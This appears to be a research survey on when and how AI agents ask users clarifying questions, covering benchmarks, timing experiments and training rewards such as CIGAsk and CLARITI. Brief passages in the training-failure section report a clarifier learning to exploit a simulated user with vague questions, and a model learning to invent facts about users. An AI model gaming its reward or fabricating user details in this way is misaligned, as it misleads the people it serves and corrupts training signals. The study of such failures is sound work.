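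Results from simulators are most reliable when the differences are large. On 24 of the Ask2Decide tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was impossible in 14 tasks with one simulator and 16 with the other, but in only one or two when the agent had all the facts from the start, so the value of the missing information is clear with either simulator. If one way of choosing questions beats another by only a few points, changing the simulator could reverse their order.

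### Making questions easier to answer

Multiple choice saves the user from composing an answer. The two-option questions about apartments and locks took little effort, but Zheng and colleagues didn't compare them with open questions, so the format may not be why they were easy. A list of options can also influence the answer. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people toward whatever the system proposes.

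Asking several questions in one message interrupts the user only once. Suppose the user loses two minutes to each interruption and spends half a minute on each answer. Three separate questions then take 7.5 minutes, while three questions in one message take 3.5. But the agent may ask questions that an earlier answer would have made unnecessary, and the user may answer only the first one.

When an agent states an assumption, the user doesn't have to reply if it's right, but has to notice if it's wrong. In the experiment on everyday decisions, people who hadn't been asked any questions pointed out the broken requirement in only 38% of flawed answers, even though the list of requirements was next to the chat. A stated assumption should be easier to spot than these unmarked errors.

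Looking the answer up requires no effort from the user, though it may make them wait, and it can be more accurate than asking. The agent that asked which year the user meant could have checked which years the website covered.

### Remembering earlier answers

An agent can also avoid a question by remembering how the user answered it before. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CAPA, a benchmark of 600 simulated coding conversations. A user who asks to "normalize" data, for example, might mean scaling it to a fixed range or expressing it in standard deviations from the mean. Each simulated user leaves out the same kinds of information every time and always wants the gaps filled in the same way. The model sees five finished conversations with that user, then gets a new unclear request and has eight turns to produce working code.

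History raised the share of requests that models solved on the first turn, without a question or a failed attempt, by an average of 15.6 percentage points across 12 models. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, from 24.3% to 60.3%. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so history mainly helped models solve requests sooner.

But much of the benefit did not depend on knowing the user. The researchers also gave three models the same number of conversations with other users. The table shows the share of requests each model solved on the first turn.

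| History | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Same user | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user, with an evidence check | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 improved almost as much when given strangers' conversations as when given the user's own raw history. The conversations may simply have made it more likely to try writing code before asking. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the user's own history than from strangers' conversations, which is better evidence that it had learned what that user meant.

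The evidence check in the last row uses another model call to look for a consistent pattern in the user's history. If it finds one, it points the coding model to the most informative conversation. Otherwise, it describes what is still unclear so the coding model can ask the user. All three models did worse on the first turn with either of two general-purpose memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem, than with the raw history. Xu and colleagues suggest that these systems store facts without identifying how the user's unclear requests usually turn out.

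CAPA's users never change their minds, so the benchmark can't measure the main risk of this approach, which is applying an old preference where it no longer holds. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of that risk called MemPABench. Its four simulated users, modeled on television characters, have preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as whether it should handle one topic at a time. Some preferences differ between work and private life, and five per user change during four months of simulated conversations.

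The study tested four memory systems with four models. The only system that clearly helped was a file of notes that the agent read in full. With it, agents chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% without memory. But when a preference differed between work and private life, they chose correctly for both in only 14% of cases, compared with 22% without memory. In 27% of cases, they applied the work preference to private life or the reverse. When a preference had changed, they were right both before and after the change in 25% of cases. They almost always chose correctly when the prompt stated the current preference, so the problem was mainly in what the memory supplied. These preferences concern how to work with the user rather than what a request means, but a remembered meaning of "net sales" could be misapplied in the same way.

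Better recall alone may not solve this. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can still influence an answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents applied accurate memories to unrelated tasks, and their failure rate on tests of excessive agreement with the user rose from 19% without memory to 37–45% with it.

An agent can reduce the risk by stating what it remembered, as in "I used net sales, as you asked last quarter." The user can then correct it. If a mistake would be serious, the agent may still need to ask again.

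## When during a task to ask

If an agent asks a question before looking at anything, it may ask about something it could have found in a file, and it may not yet know what else is missing. If it waits, it builds more of its work on a guess and may have to redo that work when the answer comes.

### What an agent misses if it asks before looking

Many gaps in a request become visible only once the agent starts work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One request asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. An agent can't tell whether this is a problem until it has checked the database's documentation for a definition.

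On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the request and a tool for asking. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. The benchmark deliberately uses gaps that become apparent during the work, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary requests.

Agents that investigate before asking can also need fewer questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models shortened descriptions of software problems and a simulated user to question. Two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions per task. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and averaged 4.6 and 6.0 questions, some of them about details they could have found in the code, but learned only about as much as the Claude models did. Because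 these are different models, exploring first may not be the only reason the Claude models asked fewer questions.

### How a guess spreads through the work

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* offers a simple model of what waiting costs. An agent's commitment to a missing fact, C(t), is the share of its actions up to time t that depend on that fact. If V(0) is what the answer would be worth at the start, its value at time t is at most:

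V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the agent adds last quarter's sales to the report in ten actions, having guessed that the user means the calendar quarter:

| Actions | What the agent does | Depends on the quarter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opens the report, finds the ledger, reads its column headings | No |
| 4–8 | Selects the quarter's sales, adds them up, inserts the figure, redraws the chart, writes a comment | Yes |
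| 9–10 | Checks the formatting, saves the file | No |

After action 3, the agent has not committed to anything, so the answer keeps its full value. After action 6, three of the six actions depend on the guess, and the answer is worth at most half its initial value. After action 8, it is worth at most 37.5%.

Under this definition, the limit rises back to 50% after action 10 because five of the ten actions depend on the guess, even though the agent has only checked the formatting and saved the file. Dividing by the number of actions in the whole task would avoid this. The limit would then be 70% after action 6 and 50% from action 8 onwards.

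The model also assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, but in this example it can. An agent that gets the answer "fiscal" after action 8 can repeat five steps and still deliver the right figure, so the answer may be worth more than the formula predicts. The formula fits better if the agent has already emailed the report to the board.

The researchers used the model to predict how quickly different kinds of information lose value. An answer about the goal should lose its value fast, because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal. An answer about an input, such as which file to use, should stay useful for longer, since the input affects only the steps that use it and the agent may find it by exploring.

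### Supplying the answer at five points in a task

To test these predictions, the researchers took 84 incomplete requests from LHAW, the collection that Pu and colleagues made by removing goals, inputs, constraints and context from complete tasks. The requests come from three benchmarks:

- **MCP-Atlas** has 36 requests for work with software tools, which usually takes 6 to 20 actions.
- **TheAgentCompany** has 30 requests for office work in a simulated company, which usually takes 6 to 49 actions.
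- **SWE-Bench Pro** has 18 requests for code repairs, which usually take 1 to 121 actions.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The usual number was the same model's average over three runs on the complete request. In two other conditions, the agent had the complete request from the start or never received the missing fact. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs.

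The score is pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The researchers scored each request-model pair 1 if any of its three attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores. Pass@3 is usually higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
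|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

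On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those with the complete request. At 30%, only about a quarter of the gain from learning the goal was left, and by 70% it was gone. Because these tasks are short, the 10% point comes after the first or second action, so the agent needed the goal almost at once. In one example, the request didn't say that the user wanted a CSV file. By the halfway point, two of three models had started producing JSON instead and had to discard three to five actions.

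Information about inputs lost its value more slowly on MCP-Atlas, but it was also worth less to begin with. The researchers say it stays useful until about the 50% point, when agents that received it scored 0.36, compared with 0.33 for agents that never did. That is a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of request and model.

Knowing the constraint from the start didn't help agents on MCP-Atlas, which scored 0.12 with or without it, so those results don't show whether timing matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, knowing the constraint from the start raised the score from 0.56 to 0.81, and learning it 90% of the way through the task still raised it to 0.68. An agent can often apply LHAW's constraints, such as date ranges, after the main work is done, but a ban on opening payroll files would be useless once the agent had opened them.

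### How far the results go

On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through a task raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71, about two thirds of the gain from having the complete request. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. Late answers may have helped so much because agents can usually revise code they have already written. Some coding tasks usually took only one action, so all five points for providing clarification coincided, which would hide part of any timing effect.

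TheAgentCompany provides little evidence about when to ask, because agents often failed even with complete requests. They scored 0.20 on the complete requests that also had a version with the goal removed, and supplying the missing goal made no clear difference at any point in the task.

The samples are also small. The steep fall for goals on MCP-Atlas is from 14 successes to 9 among 18 combinations of request and model, and the same request can appear up to four times, once per model. For missing context, there were only five such combinations on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did worse with the complete request (0.67) than without the context (0.75), presumably by chance.

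The researchers argue that the timing effects come from the tasks, because different models' scores ranked the requests in a similar order. But the models would also agree if some tasks were harder than others regardless of when the information arrived.

Inserting the answer artificially separates the timing of an answer from the agent's ability to ask for it, but it also makes the results harder to apply to real questions. The inserted message always contains exactly the right fact and may stand out more than the same fact in a long request. This could be why agents on SWE-Bench Pro scored 1.00 when a message supplied the input at 10%, but 0.83 when the request included it. An agent that hasn't noticed the gap also keeps building on its guess, while one that knows it needs an answer can do other work first, so late answers to real questions might be worth more than late insertions.

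### Late answers in other experiments

Timing had a much weaker effect in a second experiment. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) left a necessary detail out of 165 web tasks and supplied it after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the actions the agent had taken on the incomplete request.

| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% | 14% |
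| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

Opus did better when the detail came later, and Sonnet did only slightly worse. The paper also reports that late details hurt smaller models more, but its table lists the same figures for different models, so that finding is doubtful.

Many web tasks are easy to correct. In one, the agent compares walking and driving times to a university and then learns that the trip starts at Randyland. It only has to change the starting point and recalculate the route, but in one run it kept the old starting point and reported the wrong times.

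That failure didn't involve actions the agent couldn't undo. Models can also hold on to an early guess when they have only written or thought. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared complete instructions with the same information spread over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information was spread out, and the models often made early assumptions, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too much. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models with new facts while they were reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the facts came late. Adding a short instruction eliminated the loss on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones, so part of the loss comes from how models handle new information and may be avoidable.

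### When models chose to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also reports 300 sessions in which the agents could ask a simulated user questions at any point. Three models from late 2025 each completed 100 sessions on incomplete requests from TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
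| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The evidence is weak for the researchers' description of GPT-5.2 as an over-asker. Every request in these sessions lacked information, and the prompt included a warning about this and an instruction to ask for missing details. GPT-5.2 still asked nothing in almost half of its sessions. It may have asked too many questions in the rest, where it averaged 1.7 per session, while Claude never asked more than one. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude 11%, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to their questions.

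The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. On MCP-Atlas, a first question about the goal would be late if it came near the middle of a session. But the sessions behind this conclusion used office tasks, where it made no measurable difference when the agent received information about the goal. The percentages can also be misleading because they are shares of the actions in each session. In a session of four actions, a question asked as the second action counts as halfway through.

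In their own tests, Pu and colleagues found little wrong with when agents asked questions. A model that reviewed the runs flagged timing or strategy in 0% to 4% of them, depending on the agent. It flagged the quality of the questions in 45% to 97%, most often because the agent had combined several questions into one.

### Looking first and asking before the first dependent action

An agent could avoid both problems by inspecting the files first and asking just before the first action that depends on the answer. In the sales example, it would open the report, find the ledger and read the column headings, then ask which quarter the user means before action 4. According to the commitment model, waiting until then does no harm, and the agent may find the answer or notice other gaps in the meantime. Neither timing experiment tested this rule, since both supplied the answer at fixed points.

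*Designing for Doubt* proposes a rule that a harness could enforce. When the agent is about to call a tool without a required value, it has to stop, ask for that value by name and state what it will do after receiving it. This would catch an empty date field, but not a guessed date or a misunderstood goal that led the agent to choose the wrong tool.

Once an agent knows what information is missing, it may do better to ask immediately, even if it could still search for the answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can continue other parts of its task while it waits for an answer. Suppose the penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 1 for sending a question, 1 to the person for answering it, and 0.1 for a search. The search has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and the person has a 50% chance of being available in any period.

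| Other work left | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work to do, it should search for the answer before asking the person. If it has other work, it should ask first, because it can do that work while the person answers. If the person isn't available, the agent should search in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

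The best choice also depends on how quickly the person replies. Wang and colleagues simulated three or four agents sharing one person. When the person was always available, having each agent work until it was stuck, search once and then ask was 56% worse than the best possible strategy, while asking without ever searching was only 6% worse. When the person was available a quarter of the time, asking without searching was 60% worse. In the simulation, agents never act on a guess and every answer is correct, so the results account for waiting but not for redoing work.

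## Training models to ask

The methods so far mostly work around a model whose training favors answering. Developers usually train chat models partly on human ratings. Raters compare two or more replies to a user's message and pick the best one, and training makes replies like it more likely. One reply to "Add last quarter's sales to the report" might insert a figure, while another asks "Gross or net?" The rater doesn't know which figure the user wanted and may prefer the first reply because it looks finished, even if the figure is wrong.

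Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this explanation in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. Raters who judge single replies rarely see what a question leads to and have to guess what the user would prefer. In the study, a language model classified more than 23% of 600 real chatbot requests as missing something important. GPT-4 answered most such requests directly. In a simulated film-recommendation task, asking first led to better recommendations when the request left out most of the user's preferences. These results fit the explanation but don't test it, because the study didn't compare models trained in different ways.

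### Judging a question by what follows

Two papers from 2024 began to train models on what happens after they ask a clarifying question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used factual questions to which different people expected different answers. For each one, the model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, each expecting a different answer, replied to every clarifying question, and the model then answered each user. The best response was the one that led to the expected answer for the most users. Ties went to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

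The table shows how well the models' answers matched the expected ones, as an F1 score out of 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus ratings of the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
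| Chooses whether to ask, plus ratings of the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating the outcome beat rating single replies by four to six points. Resolving ambiguity can't explain the whole benefit of asking, because even on unambiguous questions Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it asked first and 25.4 when it answered directly. The simulated user knew the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers discarded any reply that included the answer itself.

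The models learned less about when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) applied the idea to everyday requests, such as asking for a pasta recipe. GPT-4 wrote an ideal response from a description of the user. Mistral 7B, a smaller model without access to the description, held ten short conversations with a simulated user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable and trained Mistral on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's responses over the original's in 72% of comparisons.

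That improvement came partly from asking better questions, but much of it came from learning to use the answers. When the original model wrote the final responses from the trained model's conversations, those responses won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulator plays out the next few turns. The reply's reward combines success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user wanted code that splits a text file into words. One reply contained code with unrequested steps, such as removing common words, and the other asked about the user's preferences. The code scored higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero for solving the task, because the code was wrong and the question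 contained no solution. When the reward took the next two or three turns into account, the question scored much higher.

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over a prompt that encouraged questions. For example, the share of mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the pass rate for code rose from 11% to 13%. They also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used CollabLLM were more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model.

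### CIGAsk: comparing the answer with and without the reply

Three systems from 2026 reward the question itself more directly. All use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same prompt several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

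question reward = 0.3 × [ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)]

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training supplies the probabilities. The system, CIGAsk, keeps the difference in brackets between −0.5 and 2. This measure resembles the expected information gain of a question, but it uses the user's actual reply and the known correct answer.

The formula gives no credit to an attempt without a question, so a second reward covers the choice to ask:

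| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

One of the paper's examples is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3. The model asks which period the user means, the user says 2019, and the probability rises to 0.9. The question earns 0.3 × ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.33. If the model asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.3 and the question earns nothing. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the totals are:

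| What the model does | Answer | Question | Choice to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

In training, CIGAsk rescales the question reward separately from the other two before combining them, so these totals are only a guide.

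The second reward is biased towards asking. Training compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference in reward between asking and not asking matters. That difference is 0.6 for an ambiguous request and 0.3 for a clear one.

The main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions on financial tables and text, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o simulated the user. All the results below are for Qwen2.5 7B, and F1 measures how closely the final answers match the correct ones.

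| Method | F1 | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for the choice to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
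| CIGAsk without the question reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Without the reward for choosing to ask, the model rarely asked. Without the question reward, it still asked often, but F1 on the requests it asked about fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The model asked needless questions about 26% of clear requests, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, about three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear ones. The same method did better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked clarifying questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

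Li and colleagues also tried calculating the question reward with the model being trained, instead of a fixed copy of it. F1 fell to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. They attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changes.

### A reward for agents that use tools

Deng and colleagues train a separate small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the history and either asks the user a question or stays silent. The Information Gain Reward is the change in the average log-probability of each token in the user's true goal:

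reward = average log P(goal, with the question and reply) − average log P(goal, without them)

Silence changes nothing and earns zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange was slightly worse than asking nothing: it lowered the average from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wanted to pay revealed the gift card's number and raised the average to −2.62, a reward of 0.65.

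The clarifier, Qwen3 1.7B, learned from simulated customer-service conversations with a retailer. The researchers tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five different models as the agent. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3%, the 3.7% improvement the paper reports. That average counts the two sets equally, and the gain is about 2.6 points when weighted by the number of tasks. An untrained Qwen3 8B clarifier lowered success slightly, to 23.0%, while asking about twice as often.

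The tests of other rewards used only Qwen3 8B as the agent:

| Clarifier | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the Information Gain Reward | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states everything at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

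Subtracting the probability measured before the question made a five-point difference. Without that step, the clarifier gets credit for what the conversation had already revealed. In the last row, the agent failed most tasks even with complete information, so better questions could not have helped it much more.

The clarifier can also ask too late. In one case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it was unclear whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade.

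### CLARITI: questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train a model to ask questions about software problems before a coding agent starts work. Rewarding the model for the agent's success would require running the agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions, which they consider too much computation. Instead, they first studied what makes questions helpful, then rewarded the model for asking questions with those qualities.

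Removing different kinds of information from real problem descriptions lowered a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% in a test on 700 of the altered descriptions. Failure was most strongly associated with missing error information, such as an error message, followed by missing details of how to implement the fix. This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap, but it determines the weights in the reward.

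For each set of questions, a language model calculates four scores:

1. the share of questions that the description doesn't already answer;
2. the share that aren't generic or repetitive;
3. the share that the complete description answers, as a stand-in for what the user knows;
4. the average importance of the information requested.

The reward is the average of the four scores. If a set scores below 0.5 on either of the first two, it gets nothing for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could do well on the third score by asking for information it already had.

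The trained model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. It learned first from 3,000 examples and then through reinforcement learning on 1,000 more problems. The table shows how often the same coding agent solved 250 test problems after different models asked the questions.

| Who asked | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
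| CLARITI after examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the score for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the score for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and came within three problems of its total on a set of 250. It recovered 75% of the drop in success rate caused by the missing information. The paper's figure of 88% is CLARITI's success rate as a share of the rate with complete descriptions, and an agent that asks nothing reaches 54% on that measure. CLARITI asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

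Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that questions users can't answer harm the agent, because the improvement over not asking almost disappeared without the third score. But without that score, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of problems with the same share, so something else must have contributed to the lost improvement. Even the full version asked mostly for information the complete description didn't contain.

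### How training goes wrong

Training can lead a model to always ask or never ask. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. They prevented this by also training it on its own final responses. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses didn't work, because those included facts about the user that had never come up in the conversation, and the model learned to make up such facts. In CIGAsk's first stage, the model was trained on conversations that included clarifying questions, but it asked none in the test. *AskBench*, the benchmark and training method in *When and What to Ask* (2026), discourages models from never asking by penalizing answers that come too early. It grades each conversation against a rubric, but Li and colleagues consider such rubrics too laborious to write for every training example.

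A model can also learn to exploit the user simulator. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the clarifier kept asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the simulator replied with the next part of the goal. They therefore made CIGAsk's simulator respond to vague questions by asking the model to be more specific.

A simulator that gives wrong answers causes a different problem, because a good question followed by a wrong reply earns little or no reward. When Qwen2.5 3B replaced GPT-4o as CIGAsk's simulated user, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 3B model's reply matched the user's intent only once. In one of the mismatches, its reply was "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant the first to the second quarter. With Qwen2.5 7B, which was right in all eight cases, F1 was 0.783.

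All three 2026 rewards need information that ordinary conversations don't supply. CIGAsk uses the correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous, the Information Gain Reward uses the true goal, and CLARITI uses the complete description. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the ambiguity label with the disagreement among sampled answers, but that is a weak sign of ambiguity. But a stronger model may not be needed to write the ideal responses. In a variant of *STaR-GATE*, Llama 3 8B filled every role and won 65% of comparisons after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal responses.

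The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM on coding conversations, then tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier on retail tasks, and it gained more on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail ones (1.4). This is encouraging, but there were only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks.

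CIGAsk does well on other ambiguous datasets because it was trained again on each one. Without further training, the model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions in NQ Open, a set of real search queries. This was probably too few, since human annotators found about 56% of the questions in that set ambiguous, according to Zhang and colleagues. Li and colleagues present the low rate as restraint.

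### Is a prompt enough?

Prompting a model is much cheaper than training it, and can help. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't specified them. This improved its film recommendations for very incomplete requests, though the model often asked more than three questions at once. They also tried learning from past conversations without changing the model. For each new request, their system found the five most similar old ones and chose the kind of response, such as a question or a direct answer, that had worked best for those. This method did slightly better than the prompt, but both tests used a simulated user who answered every question.

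Prompting worked less well than training for small models. When a prompt let Qwen2.5 7B decide whether to ask, it asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. In the writing study by Wu and colleagues, people took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the same base model given a prompt that encouraged questions. One participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over", though some people also had to repeat information to CollabLLM.

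Larger models need this training less. When the untrained DeepSeek-V3.1 asked clarifying questions for Qwen3 8B, the success rate was 18.1%, compared with 17.8% for the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek asked three times as many questions. GPT-5 also nearly matched CLARITI without being trained for the task. Its prompt asked for "a limited number" of questions but set no maximum, so with a stricter prompt it might have asked fewer. REVOIR, which uses an ordinary model to estimate the value of each question, satisfied more of users' cooking preferences than a model trained for that task.

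So far, training has mainly helped small, cheap models ask clarifying questions roughly as well as large ones, while asking fewer of them. The trained models in these studies had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested whether the same rewards would improve a leading model.

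## How much asking helps coding agents

Coding is convenient for measuring how much asking helps, because a computer can test the result. SWE-Bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problem reports, or issues, from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the code from before the fix and with tests that the agent can't see. The agent solves an issue if its changes to the code, called a patch, pass those tests.

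To make such a task interactive, researchers give the agent a vague summary of the issue, written by a language model, and let it question a simulated user that has the original. The hidden tests stay the same. Researchers also run the same agent on the summary without questions, and on the original issue. Asking about the missing details should raise the success rate by at most the difference between these two runs.

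Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that people would want the patch. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with project maintainers' decisions to accept or reject patches. The acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes). Hidden tests also miss damage outside the code, such as the wrongly deleted branches in UnderSpecBench.

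### One issue from question to patch

One of the 500 issues concerns Header.fromstring, a method in the astronomy library Astropy that fails when it receives bytes instead of text. The vague version omits the method's name and describes it as failing on bytes while its counterpart handles both text and bytes. An agent that can't ask has to search a large library for a method that fits this description.

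Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method had the problem and for an example of an input that fails. The simulator named Header.fromstring. It had no example, but said the input should contain the full header data as bytes. Most of the help comes from the first answer, which narrows the search to one method. A correct patch makes the method accept bytes as well as text, and tests can check this by calling it with each. The agent can still fail after getting the right answer, for example by breaking the method for text.

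### Ambig-SWE's three settings

This example comes from Ambig-SWE, a 2025 benchmark revised in 2026. It compares six models when they get the full issue, the summary without questions, or the summary with questions. GPT-4o plays the user. It has the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and the files that need changing, and replies that it doesn't have the information if a question goes beyond these. In the setting with questions, the prompt states that details are missing and requires the agent to ask, because the models almost never asked otherwise.

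All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked, with improvements of up to 74% according to the abstract. This must be a relative increase (from 20% to about 35%, for example) rather than a gain in percentage points, because no model solved as many as 74% of the issues after asking. The abstract doesn't name the model that improved most.

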